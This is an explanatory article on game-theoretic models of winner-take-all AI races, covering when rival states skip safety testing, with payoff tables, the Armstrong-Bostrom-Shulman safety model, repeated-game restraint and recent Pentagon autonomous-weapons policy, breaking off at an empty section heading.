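# Winner-take-all AI races and open-ended great-power rivalry

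## Rival states, costly safety and the question of when the game ends

An AI race is a competition to develop or deploy artificial intelligence (AI) first. The competitors may be firms or states, above all the United States and China. In most mathematical models of these races, the contest ends as soon as one side reaches a goal and takes the prize. Great powers, however, ordinarily expect to keep facing each other over new weapons and crises, with no set end to the rivalry, and each remembers how the other behaved.

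The difference bears on safety restraint, which means accepting slower or weaker AI capability in order to lower the risk of accidents, loss of control or unintended escalation. A state that expects to face the same rival for decades may hold back today because the rival can answer a breach tomorrow. A state that expects to win outright has less cause to worry about the answer. (A state here counts as one decision-maker with one set of aims, though real governments contain ministries, armed services and contractors that pull in different directions.)

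### What restraint costs a military

Restraint is difficult partly because testing takes time. Directive 3000.09 is the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human input. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive requires testers to check that a system works in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. According to an earlier edition, a system must be tested again if its operating state changes, including through machine learning. Software that keeps learning therefore needs repeated testing.

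The same policy requires a weapon acting on its own to complete an engagement within the time, area and other constraints its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get more input from its operator, and pausing for that input may cause it to lose to a weapon that keeps going.

Human checks also take time, although US policy requires less human involvement than the phrase "human judgment" suggests. In a separate note, the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously without approval for each shot. Pentagon planners have since written, in targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In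 Setting Military Targets*. They also warned of serious moral and legal dilemmas, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

Officials now explicitly treat delay as a risk. In a memo of 28 September 2026 on defences against drones, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. He barred the services from repeating a safety review unless a material change creates new risk, and he told approvers to issue interim approvals where testing points to low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Some of this probably removes duplicated paperwork without reducing safety, but commanders still have to go without a weapon while it is under review.

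*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) recounts how schedule pressure led the programme for the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard called the vortex ring state. The hazard later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 servicemembers. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline and did not mention a foreign rival, so the case is good evidence that militaries cut tests but rather weak evidence that rivalry makes them do it. Scharre infers from cases like this one, and from commercial accidents with self-driving cars and airline autopilots, that fear of falling behind could push militaries into a "race to the bottom" on safety. He presents this as a risk and does not claim to have observed it in military AI.

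### Harm that crosses the border

The Osprey's victims belonged to the military that had skipped the tests. A state has its own reasons to be careful when the harm falls only on its own side, and Scharre grants that militaries want weapons they can trust and effective control over their own forces. The problem is harm that also reaches the other side.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) give several examples in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper on races for risky technologies. During the Cold War, American and Soviet early-warning systems falsely reported nuclear attacks and brought both countries close to a war that neither wanted. Criminals stole and used cyberweapons that the US government had developed. President Eisenhower delegated authority over nuclear weapons to American commanders in Europe so that they could stop a Soviet invasion quickly, although he knew this raised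 the chance of an accidental nuclear war. Similarly, an AI system that analyses intelligence data could wrongly conclude that an attack is imminent and recommend striking first.

Scharre argues that speed makes matters worse. If each side automates more of its operations to keep pace with the other, the fighting may move too fast for leaders to stop it. He compares this with financial markets, where high-speed automated trading has contributed to sudden "flash crashes". Regulators responded with automatic halts to trading, but rival states have no regulator above them and would have to agree on any such halt themselves.

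A state that decides alone counts only its own share of a shared disaster, so it will test only as far as its own interest justifies. Safety restraint between rivals concerns testing beyond that point, which each side would like the other to do.

### Two states and one yearly decision

Suppose State A and State B each develop a new autonomous system every year, and each must decide whether to test it fully before fielding it, without knowing the other's decision. The table shows the payoffs for a single year, with State A's first. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a state overall.

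| | State B tests fully | State B skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| **State A tests fully** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **State A skips testing** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both states test, neither gains a lead and neither is exposed to an untested system. If only State A skips testing, it deploys its system first, and that lead is worth more to it than the added risk of an accident. State B is then behind and also exposed to State A's accidents. If both skip testing, neither gains a lead and both face the added risk. The numbers are invented, but the difficulty comes from the order in which they rank the outcomes.

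In game theory, a game is any situation in which each player's result depends on the other players' choices as well as its own. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a combination of choices from which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. In this game, if State B tests, State A gets 3 by testing and 5 by skipping. If State B skips, State A gets 0 by testing and 1 by skipping. State A therefore does better by skipping whatever State B does, and the same is true for State B. In equilibrium, both skip and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both tested.

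This game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting (here, by skipping tests) whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Two mathematicians at RAND, an American research organisation, devised the dilemma in 1950. The result doesn't depend on malice or on misreading the rival. Promises would not help by themselves, because a state that is certain its rival will keep its promise still gets 5 by breaking its own.

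Military AI may not have this structure, however. Suppose the states come to think accidents are much worse than they had believed, so that both lose a further 3 whenever either skips testing. A state that skips alone now gets 2, less than the 3 it gets when both test. A state that tests alone gets −3, while each gets −2 if both skip. Each state therefore prefers to do whatever it expects the other to do. This is a coordination game with two equilibria. To settle on the better one, where both test, each state must be confident enough that the other will test.

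Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find the same division in a RAND model of two states that choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. The states face a prisoner's dilemma when the expected gain from accelerating alone exceeds the shared harm expected from the added risk, and a coordination game when the gain is smaller than the harm. Which game they face therefore depends largely on how leaders estimate the danger, and the model optimistically assumes that both governments hold the same estimate. The original payoffs of 3, 5, 0 and 1 describe the harder case, in which even a state that trusts its rival is tempted to skip safety work.

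### Choosing once, a single winner and a known last round

Both states in the example skip their tests because they choose only once. In this one-shot game, State A can't respond when it learns that State B skipped its tests. The game has no winner, though. Both states can finish with 3, or both with 1, and both still exist afterwards.

Writers on AI races often combine a single winner with a single decision, as Abraham and colleagues do in their first model, where two states choose once, at the outset, and exactly one obtains the prize. In a winner-take-all race, the first to reach a goal takes all or nearly all of the prize and competition then stops, but the race can take a long time and involve any number of decisions. Stafford and colleagues have their players decide in every period whether to deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better, and play continues until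 someone wins or causes a disaster. Abraham and colleagues add a second model in which the states invest in each round, and each round has the same chance of producing the prize. In such races, a state has time to see what its rival does and respond before anybody has won.

A known last round can defeat restraint even where there is no winner and plenty of time. Suppose State A and State B know they will face the testing decision exactly ten times, once a year, and that each simply adds up its payoffs. In the tenth year no future remains, so they are back in the one-shot game and both skip testing. Both can foresee this in the ninth year, when testing would earn them nothing the next year, so they skip then too. The same reasoning runs back to the first year. This is called backward induction, and as Abraham and colleagues note, it leaves mutual defection in every round as the only equilibrium.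 Each state ends the decade with a total payoff of 10, when ten years of mutual testing would have brought it 30.

The argument starts from the last year, so it fails if nobody knows which year that is. In an indefinitely repeated game, which may end but at no known time, a state that skips its tests this year always risks a response from its rival next year. Game theorists call the influence of these expected later rounds on current choices the shadow of the future. It can make testing worthwhile, but doesn't always.

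A long race with one winner and no known finishing date therefore combines features of a one-shot game and a repeated one. Before the race ends, each side can respond to the other's conduct, which favours restraint. But winning may leave the loser unable to respond effectively, which discourages restraint.

### Fielding military AI and racing to AGI

The phrase "AI race" covers two competitions which need not end in the same way, or at all.

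One is the continual fielding of ordinary military AI, such as drones, targeting software and systems for analysing intelligence. Scharre argues that even "arms race" is the wrong name for it. He prefers "security dilemma", in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile, and one estimate put US defence research and development on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. That figure is old, but his point about the nature of the competition does not depend on it. States adopt a general-purpose technology over decades, with no point at which one of them has finished.

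Recent American plans fit that description. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). He said the systems would be tested in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat, so at least some testing would come after fielding. In an October letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the two men leading the preparations wrote that "the goal is not a particular drone" and that the Pentagon would expand or drop systems based on results in competitions, exercises and combat. They expect the command to exist by October 2027, and on 2 December 2026 *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare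 Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported new guidance for setting it up. The yearly choice between State A and State B simplifies this competition.

The other competition is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Abraham and colleagues define as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. Their model assumes, but does not prove, that AGI arrives in a single event that ends the game. The rationale for such an assumption is that whoever gets AGI first might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of commissioned papers, treats the American and Chinese pursuit of AGI as a danger to stability in its own right. Its contributors consider whether the greatest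 risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself.

The same two states can compete over both AGI and drones at once, and their beliefs about AGI can then affect their decisions about drones. A government deciding in 2027 whether to fully test a new drone swarm may see no end to the drone contest itself, but believe that AGI will settle the whole rivalry some time in the 2030s. For that government, the yearly testing game has a last round, perhaps with a rough date.

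If states would skip safety tests when choosing only once, can a rivalry with no known end, and the reputations they form in it, sustain restraint? And does expecting a final winner destroy that restraint, even years before anyone could win?

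## Race models in which one winner ends the game

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; a version published in *AI & Society* in 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman describe the simplest version of a race that ends when one team wins. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each team decides only how careful to be. Later modellers have kept much of this structure.

### One choice of safety

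Each of n teams has a capability c, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, which ends the race. After that, only the winner's level of safety matters. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everybody with probability 1 − s.

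A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. A larger µ makes capability matter more relative to recklessness. Safety can only vary between 0 and 1, so when µ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. A reckless team can easily overtake a more capable one when µ is small.

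Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to reality in 2013, when researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Without this knowledge, all the teams face the same decision, so one can look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. To find it, suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, while the others change nothing.

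The cut raises the team's score by ε. With two teams, it changes the result only if the rival was ahead by less than ε. Capabilities are spread evenly over a range of length µ, so the chance of that is about ε/µ, and the same figure holds for any number of teams. Winning is worth s to the team on average, since its AI works with probability s. If a rival with the same level of safety wins instead, the team gets s(1 − e) on average. The difference is se, so the expected gain from the cut is ε × se/µ.

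The loss comes from the races that the team would have won anyway. These occur with probability 1/n, and in them the team is now ε more likely to cause a disaster, so the expected loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium a small change in either direction must not pay, so the gain equals the loss. Setting se/µ equal to 1/n gives

s = µ/(en).

This holds when µ is below en, in which case the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least en, the teams take every precaution and the risk is zero.

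With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each team chooses safety of 1/2, and half of all races end in disaster. Each team expects a payoff of 1/4, because it wins half the time and half of its wins end in disaster. If both took every precaution, each would expect 1/2. But either team could then gain by being slightly less careful than the other, much as either state could gain by skipping its tests in the yearly testing game.

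Halving enmity to 0.5 lowers en to 1, which is no longer above µ, so both teams take every precaution and the risk of disaster falls from 50 per cent to zero. Adding competitors raises the risk. With five teams at full enmity, each chooses a safety level of 1/5 and the risk is 80 per cent.

### Knowing the rival's strength

The danger changes again when every team knows the others' capabilities. The most capable team then always wins, but it must limit its precautions enough that the second team has no reason to overtake it. If the leader is ahead by Δ in capability and its safety is s, the second team can draw level only by reducing its own safety to s − Δ. Its payoff is s − Δ if it overtakes and wins, and s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. Overtaking pays more whenever s is above Δ/e, so the leader must keep its safety at or below Δ/e.

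At full enmity, the leader's safety therefore equals its lead. Two capabilities drawn at random from the range 0 to 1 are 1/3 apart on average, so the average safety is 1/3 and the risk of disaster is 2/3. In a third case, where each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can be careful while weak teams take risks. The table gives the chance of disaster in all three cases for two teams and µ = 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

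| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1/2 | 0 |
| Only their own | 2/3 | 5/9 |
| Everybody's | 2/3 | 5/12 |

Ignorance is safest in both columns. This is surprising, since openness between rivals usually sounds like a good thing. The result depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins.

Armstrong and colleagues also describe a ratchet, in which each team cuts its precautions a little, sees the others do the same and cuts again until nobody wants to go further. This is an account of how teams might reach the equilibrium, and it doesn't add rounds to the game. Teams receive their payoffs only once, at the end of the race, so no team can lose anything while precautions are being cut or threaten to act against a rival afterward.

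### How much a small lead is worth

Research involves luck, so the better team does not always win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, include this luck in a model of two states racing for a powerful and dangerous military technology. They keep the payoffs of the earlier model, including enmity, and again subtract safety from capability, calling the result performance. The state with the better performance is now more likely, rather than certain, to win.

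Decisiveness, m, measures how strongly a lead in performance raises a state's chance of winning. A state with a lead of d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where exp is the exponential function. At m = 0, each state has an even chance of winning whatever the states do. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52 per cent of the time at m = 1, 73 per cent at m = 10 and 99 per cent at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the better performer becomes certain to win, and the model becomes the two-team race of Armstrong and colleagues.

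More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a state gains more from each precaution it drops and loses more if only its rival drops one. If two states at full enmity are equally capable and know it, the formulas imply that each chooses safety of 2/m once decisiveness, m, is above 2. Both are completely safe at m = 2, but safety falls to 1/2 at m = 4 and 1/5 at m = 10. The technology itself is no riskier at m = 10 than at m = 2.

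Risk usually rises with decisiveness, but not always. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk, unless it is zero, rises with decisiveness when states know nobody's capability or only their own. When both capabilities are public, they prove only that risk is higher when the race is perfectly decisive than when it is a coin toss. In their simulations of that case, risk climbs steeply and then declines mildly once the decisiveness parameter m passes about 20.

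Decisiveness also affects whether openness makes a race safer. A state that learns it is far behind may stop competing, making the race safer, but one that learns it is level may cut its precautions drastically. In a simulation with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

The main historical illustration is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk. The US government then spent heavily on the project and tested the bomb in 1945, although some physicists had feared it might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a race whose participants took less care because it had become more decisive. That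 is plausible, but the stakes also rose when the United States entered the war in December 1941, so either or both changes could have reduced the care taken.

### Enmity means more than hostility

In these models, "enmity" means the harm a state suffers from losing to the other side. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that this harm can be large because the states are already bitter rivals, or because the technology would make the winner so much more powerful that the loser would be less secure. Even bitter rivals developing a next-generation fighter jet would have fairly low enmity in this sense, because the loser would end up only slightly worse off.

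A belief that AGI will bring a decisive strategic advantage therefore raises enmity even if relations between the two governments stay the same. In the two-team example, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increased the chance of disaster from zero to one half.

An extension of the model is closer to competition in drones and targeting software, where the side that is behind also fields its systems. Overall risk then depends on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's, so each state benefits less from its own care and takes less of it. When states don't know their capabilities, enmity is full and both sides' precautions count equally, equilibrium safety is half of what it would be if only the winner's precautions counted, unless the states would be cautious enough in that case to reach the upper limit of 1.

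### Many periods and a final win

In these models, each state chooses its level of safety once. Stafford and colleagues model a race that might seem closer to a continuing rivalry, because the states choose in every period whether to deploy or wait. Two states compete for a strategic advantage from a new technology, and each is at one of three levels of knowledge about it. A state below the top level has a fixed chance of moving up one level at the end of each period. Each state knows its own level and its rival's. A state at level 2 can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or deploy the strongest version it can build, which is more likely both to win and to cause a disaster.

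The game ends when one state wins or a disaster occurs. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is the level of enmity, between 0 and 1. A disaster gives both states −1, so losing is always better than a disaster. If the game goes on forever, each state gets −q, where q is smaller than e.

Because positions change over time, the model can show how a state's place in the race affects its caution. If enmity is high, a state that is behind but still has a fair chance with weaker technology may gamble, then become more careful if it catches up. Safety research can also increase the overall risk of disaster. In one example with enmity of 0.3 and one state ahead, both states always deploy their strongest version if the risk of disaster from doing so is below about 17 per cent. Above that, there is an equilibrium in which the state that is behind waits, and above about 20 per cent there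 is one in which the leader waits too. An improvement that cut the risk of each attempt from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

States in this model sometimes hold back because deploying now is too dangerous or because they hope to win more safely later, but never because the rival would punish them.

The reason is clearest at the top level of knowledge, where a state can deploy without any risk of failure or disaster. If only one state has reached that level, it deploys fully and wins. Suppose instead that both have reached it, and that e is 0.8 and q is 0.2. If both deploy fully, each has an even chance of losing and expects −0.4. Both would prefer that neither ever deployed, which would give each −0.2. But a state that deploys while the other waits gets 0 immediately and ends the game, so the other can't respond. Both therefore deploy, and Stafford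 and colleagues show that this is the only equilibrium. Threats can't change it because there is no later period in which to carry them out.

Before either state reaches the top, a threat of retaliation could in principle deter risk-taking. If State A deployed a risky version but neither won nor caused a disaster, play would continue, and State B could respond by taking risks that State A would rather it did not take. The model excludes such responses because it allows only Markov strategies, which depend only on the current position and not on how the players reached it. If both states know as much as they did before State A's attempt, State B must act exactly as it would have if State A had waited.

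How much this exclusion matters depends on the speed of research. In some of the numerical examples, a state has a 25 per cent chance per period of learning enough to move up. If two states are level at the middle stage and neither deploys, it takes a little over two periods, on average, for at least one to reach the top. Another example uses a 1 per cent chance, which raises the average to about fifty periods, plenty of time for a state to observe its rival and react.

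Stafford and colleagues reasonably defend the restriction. It is fairly standard in work on arms races, and it lets them study policies that change material conditions, such as the harm from losing or the odds of a disaster. They recommend other kinds of equilibrium for future research. Still, a race with fifty periods and no memory can't show whether a reputation for restraint would help.

### The same finishing line in newer models

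Modellers still assume a single winner, though the technology has changed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending more on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for safety. When the industry's total resources are fixed, splitting them among more firms shifts effort towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe.

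Once the number of firms passes a certain point, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI has become negative. Dziuda explains why in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work. A firm that drops out still suffers if someone else causes a catastrophe, so it might as well stay in and hope to win.

According to the same account, a firm can gain by committing to a slower and safer course, because its competitors should then slow down too, but only if they believe the commitment. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, class the model and that of Armstrong and colleagues as static games, in which firms make once-and-for-all decisions. A firm in such a game has no earlier promises to cite as proof of good faith. Firms, unlike rival states, might turn to contracts or regulators to make a promise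 binding.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of the prize from the effect of shared harm. In the model, three AI labs race for commercial leadership, and a catastrophe caused by one destroys what all of them stand to win. In a scenario where racing at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, they get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. Racing is riskier than the common rule partly because labs want to beat each other and partly because each ignores most of the harm it could do to the rest. Removing the contest for the prize first eliminates over 90 per cent of this difference in risk, but the share depends on which cause is removed first, and the average over both orders is 65 per cent. In a scenario with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe,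 the average is 44 per cent.

These figures don't measure how strongly the prize motivates competitors in reality, because Gan sets the strength of that motive so that the labs race at a speed chosen in advance. But they suggest that fear of shared harm would restrain competitors much more if no prize depended on finishing first.

Models of states also have a single winner, like the one-shot game from RAND, but their conclusions differ. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the AGI race as a question of when to deploy. The risk of catastrophe enters every player's payoff and cancels out of the condition that determines when they deploy, so even an enormous catastrophe deters no one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also has a single decision and a race that stops when one state succeeds, yet it argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium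 on superintelligence. Leaders may therefore stop even in a game they play only once, if they think the technology is dangerous enough and that waiting will spare them the danger.

### What a fixed ending leaves out

These models are useful for races that actually end. They show how the danger changes when there are more competitors, when losing is worse, or when a small lead matters more. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues, Emery-Xu and colleagues, and Stafford and colleagues, greater enmity either increases the risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to make races safer by making defeat less frightening.

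But enmity is a fixed number that has to represent everything that happens after the race. If the technology works, a loser gets the same payoff however much care the winner took. Similarly, a winner faces no later penalty for having frightened its rival during the race.

Models that end when one team wins leave out the rivals' later dealings, which could lead them to choose more safety. In the first model, two teams at full enmity with µ = 1 each choose safety of 1/2. If they will keep dealing with each other, a team that gives up some safety might lose a quarter of that amount in later dealings, whoever wins. The gain from a tiny cut of ε in safety is still ε × s, but the cost is now ε/2 plus ε/4. Safety therefore rises to 3/4, and the chance of disaster falls from 1/2 to 1/4. The figure of a quarter is invented, and the example assumes that each team can see how careful the other was.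 A model that ends when one team wins cannot be used to study whether rival states could and would impose such a cost on each other.

These models also cannot be used to study whether the loser might copy the technology within a few years and become a threat again, or whether a state that kept its word about drones could more easily make a believable promise about AGI.

The modellers know they are simplifying. Armstrong and colleagues note that one could add a dynamic process, but hold that the simple version is enough for useful insights. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* lists among its limitations the single decision and the assumption that the race stops when one side succeeds, and argues that game theorists must trade realism against simplicity. That defence is fair, because a model with many rounds, changing capabilities and long memories can have so many equilibria that it predicts very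 little.

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that ending the game with one winner can be realistic, not just mathematically convenient. The winner may gain so much power, so suddenly, that it makes little sense to think of the two states as bargaining over shares of a pie. They cite Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. If he is right, hardly any rivalry would remain after the race, so little is lost by ending the models there. However, his remark is not evidence that AI will have this effect.

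Stafford and colleagues make a weaker claim, that the prize in their model could be a long-term strategic advantage or a short-term one that matters enough to start a race. If the advantage is short-term, the loser will eventually be able to respond, and the winner has to account for that response before it deploys.

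## How an open-ended rivalry can sustain restraint

Restraint benefits a state if its rival's response to a lack of restraint would be harmful enough, soon enough and likely enough. In the yearly testing game, for example, each state gets 3 a year if both test fully and 1 if both skip. If only one state skips, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose the two states will face this decision repeatedly, and neither knows which year will be the last.

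### One good year against many bad ones

A state using a trigger strategy cooperates until it sees the other side defect, then defects for a set time or for good. Suppose both states follow the harshest version, so each will skip for good once it sees the other skip. If State A skips this year, it gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. From next year on, both skip, so State A gets 1 instead of 3 and loses 2 each year the rivalry lasts.

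How much those losses matter today depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one unit of payoff in the next round. It combines impatience with the ending chance, the probability that a given round is the last. A government might value a unit of next year's payoff at 0.95 today if the rivalry were certain to continue. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the rivalry ends before then, δ is 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855.

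A payoff two years away is worth δ² of its face value, one three years away δ³, and so on. Testing every year is therefore worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Skipping now is worth 5 + δ + δ² + …, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Testing is worth at least as much when δ is 0.5 or more. In general, with T for the payoff from skipping alone, R for mutual restraint and P for mutual skipping, restraint holds if

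δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the testing game this is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5, which isn't hard to meet. The government that values next year at 0.95 could believe each year that the rivalry had a 47 per cent chance of ending and still do better by testing.

The threat is also believable, because once State B expects State A to skip, State B's own best choice is to skip too.

Skipping for good is a drastic response to a single breach, and shorter punishments can work. One year of mutual skipping is too little, because State A's loss of 2 next year counts for less than its gain of 2 this year. Two years are enough if δ + δ² is at least 1, which requires a δ of at least about 0.62. Three years are enough if δ is at least about 0.54.

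States have good reason to prefer a shorter punishment if they sometimes make mistakes. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that one of them wrongly concludes that the other has skipped. If they punish for good, restraint has only a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten years, even though nobody has cheated. If the punishment lasts two or three years, they can return to restraint afterwards.

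### Cheating that stays hidden

In the example so far, State B has known by the following year that State A skipped its tests. In practice, a state runs or skips its tests inside its own facilities, and a rival may notice only that a system arrived suspiciously early or failed badly some years later.

If State B needs k rounds to find out, State A gets 5 in each of those k years before the punishment begins. The punishment is then worth only δᵏ of what it would be worth today, and restraint holds if

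δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

If detection takes four years, δ must be at least about 0.84, because 0.84 to the fourth power is roughly 0.5. The government that could tolerate a 47 per cent chance each year of the rivalry ending when it expected immediate detection can now tolerate only about 11 per cent. If detection takes ten years, δ must be at least about 0.93, and the tolerable chance falls to about 2 per cent.

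In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) derives an equivalent condition for a game in continuous time. His condition depends on the detection lag multiplied by the rate at which states discount the future, so halving the lag does as much for restraint as halving the discount rate. This is useful for policy because governments can improve monitoring far more easily than they can make each other patient.

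Fearon's lag also covers the time a state needs to respond after it has noticed. If State B sees the skipped tests at once but needs three years to change its own programme, State A still gets most of the benefit it would have got from hiding them.

### A known last year

In the ten-year version of the testing game, restraint unravelled by backward induction from the known last year. Trigger strategies can't prevent this, even if the states are perfectly patient (δ = 1).

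Compare a rivalry with an ending chance of 10 per cent every year. It also lasts ten years on average, but there is always a next year to worry about. For states that are otherwise fully patient, δ is 0.9, comfortably above the 0.5 they need. Two rivalries of the same expected length can therefore have opposite results. (This assumes that the rivalry simply stops. An uncertain end that also hands somebody a prize is a different matter.)

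Fearon attaches little practical importance to the unravelling argument because it fails under small changes to its assumptions, such as leaving the players slightly unsure of the end date. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, show that a small doubt about the other player can also prevent the unravelling.

Their argument works like this in the testing game. Suppose each state thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival is committed to the trigger strategy no matter what, even in the last year. With N years left, a state that tests until it sees the other skip gets 3N if the rival is committed. If the rival is not, the state at worst gets 0 once and then 1 a year. Skipping now would bring it at most 5 once and then 1 a year. Testing is therefore better whenever at least 25 years remain.

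A rivalry with a known end a century away could therefore be restrained for most of its length. The same argument gives much less assurance when the known end is ten years away. To guarantee testing even in the first year, it requires each state to put the chance of a committed rival at about 24 per cent. These bounds are cautious, and restraint might last longer than they guarantee. But a government that expects a fixed end within a decade has more reason to worry about unravelling than one that expects it in a century.

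### The folk theorem

Even without a last round, restraint is only one possible result. If State A is sure that State B will skip every year whatever happens, State A should skip every year too. That pair of strategies is an equilibrium for any discount factor.

Fudenberg and Maskin prove a general result about what else can happen, known as the folk theorem because game theorists knew a version of it before anyone published it. In any indefinitely repeated game between two players, consider the average payoff that each can guarantee itself however the other behaves. The players can reach any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives both more than this, in an equilibrium whose threats are believable, if they are patient enough. (With three or more players, the theorem needs an extra condition.)

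A state in the testing game can guarantee itself 1 a year by always skipping. Both states can therefore test every year and get 3 each, but they can also take turns skipping and average about 2.5 each. They can even settle into a pattern where State A tests every year and State B tests only two years in three, which gives State A an average of about 2 and State B about 3.7. State A accepts this because it expects only 1 a year if it objects.

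One of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples is a prisoner's dilemma in which the critical discount factor is also one half. When the discount factor is lower, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round, but many others exist as soon as it reaches one half.

The theorem therefore shows that restraint is possible but gives no reason to predict it. The economist Jean Tirole called the number of equilibria the theorem allows "an embarrassment of riches", and Fudenberg and Maskin themselves wrote in 1993 that the theory had been somewhat disappointing because it makes no sharp predictions. Two nuclear powers that expect to deal with each other for another fifty years could sustain safety restraint, or they could just as well skip their safety tests the whole time, each correctly expecting the other to do the same.

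### Rival states as repeated players

The political scientist Robert Axelrod's *The evolution of cooperation* (2006, first published in 1984) describes computer tournaments in which strategies played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. The most robust was tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move. It never defects first, it retaliates at once, it forgives, and an opponent can easily work out what it will do.

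In the testing game, tit-for-tat sustains restraint only if the discount factor is at least 2/3. A state that skips once and then goes back to testing gains 2 in the first year and loses 3 in the second, when it tests and its rival skips in return. The threshold is higher than 0.5 because a cheater can end the punishment by accepting one bad year.

The tournaments favoured cooperation by using long games. In the 62-entry tournament with an uncertain end, the chance of another round was 0.99654, so a game lasted 289 rounds on average. If rivals made one decision a year, a game of that length would take nearly three centuries. The results are therefore better evidence for how rivals might handle frequent encounters, such as patrols or satellite passes, than for how they might make yearly decisions about weapons programmes.

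In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, Axelrod and Keohane (1985) apply these ideas to states. "Anarchy" means only that no government stands above them. Axelrod and Keohane explain much of the cooperation and discord in world politics by how far states' interests overlap, the shadow of the future and the number of players. They add that whether reciprocity works also depends on how states link issues and on the institutions in which they negotiate, and that perceptions are often decisive.

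A government that can't tell whether its rival has tested an AI targeting system might still be able to retaliate over trade or satellites, if it has better information there. Fearon gives the example of an implicit understanding about spy satellites, in which each side leaves the other's alone because it could lose its own. An institution that brings officials together regularly can also make later rounds more certain and help each side see what the other is doing. But when issues are linked, a quarrel over tariffs can end cooperation on testing.

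The number of players matters because a player that skips tests to punish one rival endangers all the others. If five states field autonomous weapons and one of them cheats, the other four can punish it by lowering their own standards, but they would also expose each other to more accidents.

### How people behave in the laboratory

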